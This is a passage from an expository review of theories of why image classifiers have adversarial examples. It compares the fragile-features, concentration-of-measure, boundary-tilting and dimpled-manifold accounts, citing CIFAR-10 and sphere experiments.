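| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured a flaw in the random version. A perturbation towards "frog" can also add a trace of the features that people use to recognise frogs. A linear classifier trained on the random set using only ten provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. (Goh compares this with 88%, which is the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) The same test gave 6.81% on the next-class set, so leakage doesn't explain the result for that set.

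The next-class set is also the stricter test, because a network that learned from the visible content would give each test image the next class's label, such as "frog" for a dog. The trained network gave the next class for 16.2% of test images and the true class for 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the next class rose to 65.5% and the true class fell to 5.8%.

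The account also explains why attacks transfer. If an attack reverses patterns in the data, it should fool any other network that has learned the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. This trend is suggestive, but five architectures are too few to establish a general rule.

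### Adversarial examples that are not features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that exploit one network's peculiarities. The attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class while keeping ten separately trained networks correct:

$$L\big(f(x),y_{\text{wrong}}\big)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L\big(f_i(x),y\big).$$

The table compares it with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For the last two columns, Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with each kind of perturbation.

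| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Trained network gives true class | Trained network gives next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

These examples hardly transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the true classes. Even the result in the PGD row is weaker than the original one, because the trained network relied on the visible content more often than on the fragile features. With $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 2.5, the order reversed, and the network predicted the true class 33.2% of the time and the next class 27.3%. Which kind of feature the network relies on more often therefore depends on how the attack perturbs the images.

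Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile direction in the data. Each image is all black or all white with faint pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the images perfectly even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such images was robust after one pass. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped almost every test image. This result agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's smoothness theorem, which also concerns models that fit label noise.

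Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never claimed that every adversarial example is a feature or that the dataset is the only cause. They claim that fixing bugs won't be enough while networks also rely on fragile features. They added that Nakkiran's examples support their account of transfer, since the perturbations that failed to transfer were also the ones networks learned nothing from.

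How common each kind is depends on the budget. An example counts as a bug here if it shifts the outputs of retrained copies of the network by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. By this measure, Crawford and colleagues found that bugs made up 39.6% of successful PGD attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 3/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are also easier to undo by altering the image. After random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes, 85.7% of deliberately non-transferable examples went back to their correct label, while 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong one.

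The measure has a weakness, because the copies share an architecture as well as the data. A pattern they all respond to could come from either. Two further results suggest that the data don't settle the matter alone:

- Crawford and colleagues repeated the "robust" dataset experiment with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. At 8/255 the network trained on it kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks used fragile features, so the network had evidently formed new ones from images meant to contain none.
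- Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features were of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Robust and natural features carried over well. They describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

The experiments show that fragile, predictive patterns exist and that networks use them. But the training method helps determine which patterns are useful to a network, so the experiments don't show that these patterns are a property of the data alone.

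### Small errors in many dimensions

In a space with many dimensions, even a very small set of errors can lie close to almost every point. A second group of explanations uses this property to account for adversarial examples without assuming fragile features.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied adversarial examples in a task where the correct label is always known. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and found no errors in 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that moved points only along their own sphere found errors an average of 0.18 away on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

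The explanation is concentration of measure. On a unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a typical size of only $1/\sqrt n$, so almost all points lie near the equator, whichever direction we call north. Suppose that the classifier is wrong on a set $E$ and right on a share $p\ge\tfrac12$ of the sphere. An isoperimetric inequality, which limits how compactly a set of given size can sit, shows that $E$ lies farthest from the other points on average when it is a cap around one pole. Even that cap reaches almost to the equator, which gives

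$$\text{average distance to } E\;\lesssim\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}.$$

For $n=500$ and an accuracy of 99%, the limit is $2.33/22.4\approx0.10$. Doubling it requires cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. The limit holds for any classifier, however smooth. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, with training data ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and the distances they measured came close to the limit.

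In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Ali Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to data that look more like images, using the cube in which every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. They proved that most images in the cube have adversarial examples, provided that the distribution of each class isn't too concentrated. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the guarantee is much weaker on the cube than on the sphere.

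In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi assumed that a smooth generator turns a vector of Gaussian noise into an image. Any region that holds 1% of the probability is, on average, within about 2.3 of a random noise vector. By comparison, two random 100-dimensional noise vectors are about 14 apart. If the generator has Lipschitz constant $K$, two vectors 2.3 apart produce images at most about $2.3K$ apart.

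### Do images fill their space?

The theorems for the sphere and the cube assume that the data are spread fairly evenly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that images are not, because neighbouring pixels are similar and become more so as resolution increases. Larger images therefore occupy a smaller share of the available space. Their extra detail should make them easier to classify, so if networks become more vulnerable instead, the networks are probably the cause.

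*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves a formal version of this objection. If a robust classifier exists for data in a unit ball, at least one class must put most of its probability into a tiny share of the volume. This is because every robustly classified point needs a margin of width $\varepsilon$ around it, and removing such a margin in $n$ dimensions leaves at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of the ball. With 3,072 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is about $4\times10^{-14}$. Robustness therefore requires concentrated data, which the inevitability theorems exclude by assumption. The theorem does not show that concentrated data are sufficient.

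Existing networks are also evidence against the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable at the usual perturbation sizes. Ilyas and colleagues note that researchers can train reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets, which would be impossible if a geometric limit ruled out robustness at those sizes. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that concentration of measure probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

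Human vision looks like another counterexample, though the evidence is indirect. The inevitability theorems apply to any classifier, including a person, and the eye has millions of receptors, yet faint patterns seldom change what people see. If people really are robust, natural images must violate the theorems' assumptions. But nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so people have mostly been tested with transfer attacks, which are perturbations designed for neural networks. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that images perturbed this way can influence people's choices when shown for less than a tenth of a second.

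### A tilted boundary

Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin, in *A boundary tilting perspective on the phenomenon of adversarial examples* (2016), located the problem in the directions along which the data hardly vary. Suppose that every image is a point on the horizontal axis of a plane, with one class at $(-1,0)$ and the other at $(1,0)$. A classifier with the score $x_1+kx_2$ labels both correctly for any $k$, because $x_2$ is always zero. Its boundary passes through the origin at a distance from each class of

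$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}} .$$

With $k=0$ the boundary is vertical and its distance from $(1,0)$ is 1. With $k=10$ the boundary lies almost along the data, and the distance falls to about 0.10. An attacker can then reach the boundary by moving from $(1,0)$ to $(0.99,-0.10)$, a step almost entirely in the direction in which the data do not vary.

This account is geometric, but it concerns where the boundary lies. Dividing each score by $\sqrt{1+k^2}$ gives both classifiers a slope of exactly 1 without moving their boundaries. Only the lead at the image then differs, at 1 for one classifier and 0.10 for the other.

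Tanay and Griffin blamed the tilt on overfitting and suggested stronger regularisation. Ilyas and colleagues reply that if the tilt came only from overfitting, perturbations along it would carry no information about the classes, and networks trained on the next-class images would have learned nothing useful. In their two-coordinate example, the boundary tilts just as steeply, but it does so because the second coordinate predicts the label.

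Tilt alone can't explain the measurements of real boundaries, which must also bend. If the boundaries between ten classes were flat, at most nine would surround an image, so a search through mutually perpendicular directions would stop finding a boundary after nine. Paiton and colleagues found one close by in all 50 directions they tried.

Tilting does occur when the data leave some directions unused. Each training step adds a combination of the training images to the first layer's weights, so the weights keep their random starting values along any direction perpendicular to all the images. Daniely cites work by Odelia Melamed and colleagues, who proved that trained two-layer networks can have adversarial examples for this reason. Bai and colleagues created almost the same situation artificially by inserting constant pixels between real ones.

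### The dimpled manifold

Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel proposed a curved version in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). They assume that natural images lie close to a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In their model, images of cats and dogs are like dots on a tabletop, and the decision boundary is like a flexible sheet. Early in training, the sheet settles almost flat against the table. Later training bends it slightly below the cats and slightly above the dogs.

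With these shallow dimples, the sheet classifies every image correctly, but a short step straight up or down crosses it. That step leads off the manifold of natural images, which would explain why perturbations look meaningless. The model could also explain the next-class experiment differently. A perturbed cat with the label "dog" sits just across the old sheet, so a new network that fits many such points may rebuild much of the same sheet without learning any fragile features of dogs.

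Their main evidence is hard to interpret. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and found that attacks confined to the manifold needed much larger perturbations. But confining an attack to any $k$ of $d$ directions weakens it. If the directions have no special relation to the gradient, the available slope shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image and $k=128$, the attacker needs a perturbation about five times larger, even if the directions have nothing to do with images.

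Gilmer's spheres also show that adversarial examples don't have to lie off the data manifold, because the attack stayed on the manifold and still found errors nearby. The dimpled manifold model may describe photographs better than it describes spheres, but it is difficult to test because nobody knows the true manifold of photographs.

### Which accounts are compatible

Most of these explanations are compatible with the landscape argument. If the correct label's score leads that of the nearest wrong label by $m$ on some image, and an error lies at distance $r$ from that image, the lead must fall by at least $m/r$ per unit of distance on average between them. Any account that places errors close to confidently classified images therefore implies that the score is steep somewhere between them. Fragile features or leftover random weights could cause this steepness.

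Curvature also fits the distinction between bugs and features. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around individual examples and saw sharp pits around bugs, while the surface around feature-based examples curved about as much as it did around ordinary images. If these few plots are typical, flattening the loss removes bugs more easily than fragile features. Superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, is compatible with both accounts because it is one way a network could turn many faint patterns into a large change in score.

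The conflict is over the third premise, that reducing slope and curvature makes a model robust. If fragile features carry real information, a robust network has to give some of it up, as in the two-coordinate example. If concentration sets the limit, flattening cannot move the errors farther away unless it also reduces their number. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) formalises a related distinction between the existence of vulnerable regions near the data and the ability of a particular attack to reach them. The data and dimension accounts address only whether such regions exist.

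### Where the predictions differ

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool networks with other architectures. The concentration theorems don't explain this transfer, because they limit how far an input is from an error but not where that error lies. Tilts that come from random starting weights should differ between networks, so they don't predict transfer either. Shared features do predict it, as does superposition when networks arrange their features alike. The frequency of transfer therefore favours these two accounts for most PGD examples, although Nakkiran's attack shows that transfer is not universal.

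Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training spread the nearest wrong labels more evenly for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For deer, the entropy of these labels, which measures how evenly they are spread, rose from 1.41 to 1.98. The measurement covers only ten images per class, but it doesn't fit the simplest version of the features account, in which adversarial training just replaces fragile features with the ones people use. If that were right, robust networks should mostly confuse classes that look alike to people.

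Enlarging a picture by copying its pixels adds no pattern and leaves the data in the same small subspace, so explanations based on fragile features or concentration of the data predict no extra vulnerability. The explanation based on the gradient's growth as $\sqrt d$ does predict it. So does the one based on leftover random weights, because the copies create new unused directions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed the $\sqrt d$ growth, but only at perturbation budgets far below the usual ones. In the spheres task, where the data fill their surface, Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors below 100 dimensions. The number of dimensions can therefore affect vulnerability through the data, but in the image experiment it did so through the classifier. Daniely's 2025 proof for random convolutional networks likewise needs no assumption about how images are distributed.

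If overfitting tilts the boundary, more images should make ordinary training robust. Gilmer and colleagues found that more data had this effect in the spheres task, using a network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. After training on a million points, the network made no errors in 20 million samples, even though most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length. The errors in length averaged out for random points, but an attacker could exploit them. With unlimited data, every axis had the right length and no adversarial examples remained.

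Photographs behave differently. An ordinary transformer trained on more than a million ImageNet pictures still had 0% robust accuracy at 1/255. The features account predicts this, because more pictures also help a network learn fragile patterns. More data does help adversarial training, as shown by the leading CIFAR-10 network, which used 300 million synthetic images. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues described a theoretical case in which one example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows as $\sqrt d$. Ilyas and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that robust training keeps a network from using fragile features, so it learns less from each image and needs more images.
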